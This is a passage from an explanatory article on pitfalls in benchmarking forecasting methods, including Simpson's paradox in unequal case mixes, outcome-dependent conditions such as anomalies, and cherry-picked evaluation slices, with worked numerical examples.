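If two methods have expected shortfalls of 30% and 40% on their worst 10% of series, and both average 5% on the other series, their overall averages are 7.5% and 8.5%. Someone who forecasts thousands of products and can check the few worst forecasts by hand might do as well with the second method as with the first.

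The overall average also gives little weight to the first period ahead, where ETS and Theta won. It makes up one twelfth of each monthly forecast and a quarter of each quarterly one. Two thirds of the series are monthly, so the first period has a weight of

$$0.665\times\frac{1}{12}+0.335\times\frac{1}{4}=0.139$$

or about 14%. A company that only needs next month's number would be choosing its method almost entirely on forecasts it will never use.

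Some of these results changed in the version that Cerqueira and colleagues published in *Machine Learning*, where the overall leader is another neural network, PatchTST, instead of NHITS. The results by condition stayed much the same, with neural networks ahead of classical methods only for forecasts of more than one period, and ETS and Theta more robust to anomalies. The result for hard series is less certain, because NHITS led on them in 2024 but lost to three classical methods in the preprint. The definition of "hard", the horizons and the set-up of the methods all changed between the two studies, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

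This fits the findings of Brigato and colleagues (2026) in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. They trained about 5,000 networks to compare eight models on 14 datasets, and slight changes to the set-up or the metrics removed the apparent improvement of new models over older ones.

### Better at both horizons and worse overall

In the studies by Cerqueira and colleagues, every method forecast the same series over the same periods. If an evaluator doesn't ensure this, the overall average can reverse the result of every comparison within it. In this invented illustration, method P is better than method Q at both horizons:

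| | sMAPE, short horizon | sMAPE, long horizon | Short cases | Long cases | Overall sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 12% | 20 | 80 | 10.4% |
| Q | 5% | 14% | 80 | 20 | 6.8% |

P's overall score is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4, and Q's is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 14 = 6.8. P has the lower error on both easy and hard cases, but Q has the lower overall error because 80 of its 100 cases were easy. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

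The difference between the overall scores splits into a part due to accuracy and a part due to the case mix. Let $p_c$ and $q_c$ be the errors of P and Q in condition c, and let $u_c$ and $v_c$ be the shares of their cases in that condition. Then

$$\sum_c u_c p_c-\sum_c v_c q_c=\sum_c u_c(p_c-q_c)+\sum_c (u_c-v_c)\,q_c$$

In the example, the first sum is 0.2 × (-1) + 0.8 × (-2) = -1.8 points, which is P's real advantage. The second is -0.6 × 5 + 0.6 × 14 = +5.4 points, the penalty for its harder cases. They add up to the 3.6 points by which P seems worse. If both methods are tested on the same cases, the second sum is zero, and a method that is better in every condition is also better overall.

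Unequal mixes can arise unintentionally. A program may crash on short series, or a team may submit only the forecasts it trusts. This happened with the language models that answered questions about time, because MASE excluded each model's unreadable answers.

Scores in different publications usually come from different cases too. Most methods in ModelRadar have an sMAPE of 5% to 7%, and 95% of its series come from M4, which Smyl won with 11.37%. These scores aren't directly comparable. ModelRadar leaves out the yearly series, which hardly matters, since Smyl's average on M4's monthly and quarterly series was still 11.3%. But its forecasts also reach only 12 months ahead instead of 18, and 4 quarters instead of 8. If errors grow with the square root of the horizon, as they do for a random walk, the shorter horizons would bring Smyl's score down to about 9%. The rest of the gap could come from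 different test dates, or from a program that computes the halved version of sMAPE, although the paper gives the full formula.

The simplest safeguard is to score every method on the same cases and replace a missing forecast with the baseline's, as some benchmarks do. If that is impossible, say because one method has been retired, the evaluator can score each condition separately and combine the scores with fixed weights. With equal weights for the two horizons, P scores 8.0% and Q 9.5%. Fixed weights correct only for the conditions that the evaluator has separated. If P's long forecasts reach 18 months ahead and Q's only 7, P is still at a disadvantage within the "long" group.

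When two methods each win in a different condition, as ETS and NHITS do at the first and last periods, their overall ranking depends on the weights, even if the weights are fixed. The weights should therefore reflect how often the user needs each kind of forecast.

### Conditions that depend on the outcome

A forecast's horizon and frequency are known before it is made, but whether a value is an anomaly depends on the value itself. Scoring only surprising outcomes favours extreme forecasts.

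Suppose a product sells 100 units in nine months out of ten and 200 in the tenth, and nobody can tell in advance which month it will be. One forecaster always predicts 100 and another always predicts 200. If an evaluator scores only the 200-unit months, the first has an sMAPE of 66.7% and the second has 0%. Over all months, the first has 6.7% and the second has 60%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) is named after this problem. It cites an analysis of a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists, in which good performance on extreme cases was associated with worse performance overall.

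Grouping products by actual sales also creates a bias, so Tichy bases volume bands on the forecast instead. The direction of the bias depends on the context, as Tichy shows in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023). Ten luxury cars sold in a day at a small dealer were probably under-forecast, and ten bottles of orange juice sold in a supermarket were probably over-forecast, even if both forecasts were as good as possible.

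Cerqueira and colleagues suggest ETS or Theta to users who care about accuracy in anomalous periods. This advice is hard to follow because users must choose a method before knowing which periods will be anomalous, and NHITS was better on ordinary observations. Some anomalies may not be real surprises. Random walk with drift, which extends a series' past trend, ranked sixth overall but third on anomalies in 2024, possibly because some anomalies continued a trend that the seasonal naive forecast had missed.

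ModelRadar also averages the errors on anomalies over observations, not over series. If sales permanently double, all twelve months of the forecast may count as anomalies, which would give that one event twelve times the weight of a single odd month.

The definition of hard series has a similar weakness, because it uses the seasonal naive method's errors in the test period. It combines series that nobody could have forecast with series for which repeating last year's value was the wrong approach. SES ignores seasons and did well on non-seasonal data, which may partly explain why it ranked first on the hard series. Series of small counts are also likely to be "hard" under sMAPE, since their unavoidable error is large relative to their size.

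An evaluator could instead measure difficulty by the baseline's error on each series before the test period. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of systems that forecast answers to questions, uses the forecasts themselves. For a question with a numerical answer, difficulty is the relative width of each system's 90% interval, with the median taken across systems:

$$U=\operatorname{median}\frac{2\,(h-l)}{|h|+|l|}$$

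Here l and h are the ends of the forecast interval. The formula is sMAPE applied to these two values, so an interval from 80 to 120 gives 40%. The study then divides the questions into three groups of about equal size, from easy to hard. The grouping doesn't use the outcomes, so it can't reward a lucky extreme forecast. However, it does depend on which systems take part, and a question can look easy just because most of them are overconfident.

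### Picking a favourable slice

The more ways an evaluator splits the results, the easier it is to find a subset on which a favoured method wins. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of datasets for classifying time series, demonstrates this with a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of each series before comparing them. The method does poorly on the archive as a whole, but it beat the baseline on all twenty datasets the researchers chose to report. A reader who saw only those twenty could not have known how the researchers had picked them.

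Chance alone will also produce favourable slices. If two methods are equally good and an evaluator tests 20 independent slices at the usual 5% significance level, the probability of at least one "significant" difference is 1 - 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Small slices make this worse because their averages are noisy. If the difference between two methods' sMAPE varies from series to series with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average difference over 100 series has a standard error of 0.5 points. A gap would have to be about 1 point to stand out, which is half the range in which most ModelRadar methods lie. Over the roughly 7,580 hard series in ModelRadar, the standard error would be only 0.06 points, so noise is a minor concern for its main slices but not for narrower ones. If 5% of the 518 yearly tourism series in the 2024 study were hard, for example, that slice would contain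 about 26 series.

The remedy is to name the conditions, thresholds and weights before scoring, and to publish the results for all of them, including those on which the favoured method loses. How a condition is defined matters as much as what it is called, as the hard series show. Cerqueira and colleagues report losses as well as wins for their leading method, which is a good sign, and their horizon and frequency splits are obvious choices that leave little room for manipulation. However, they chose the methods for their detailed analysis after seeing the results, keeping those that ranked in the top three on at least one dimension. This makes a method that did well on one slice by chance more likely to get attention, though the effect is probably small with slices this large.

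An evaluator who names conditions in advance may miss the one that matters. *Mast* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second model to learn which properties of a series precede large errors. An evaluator can use such a search to find candidate conditions, then test them on series not used in the search.
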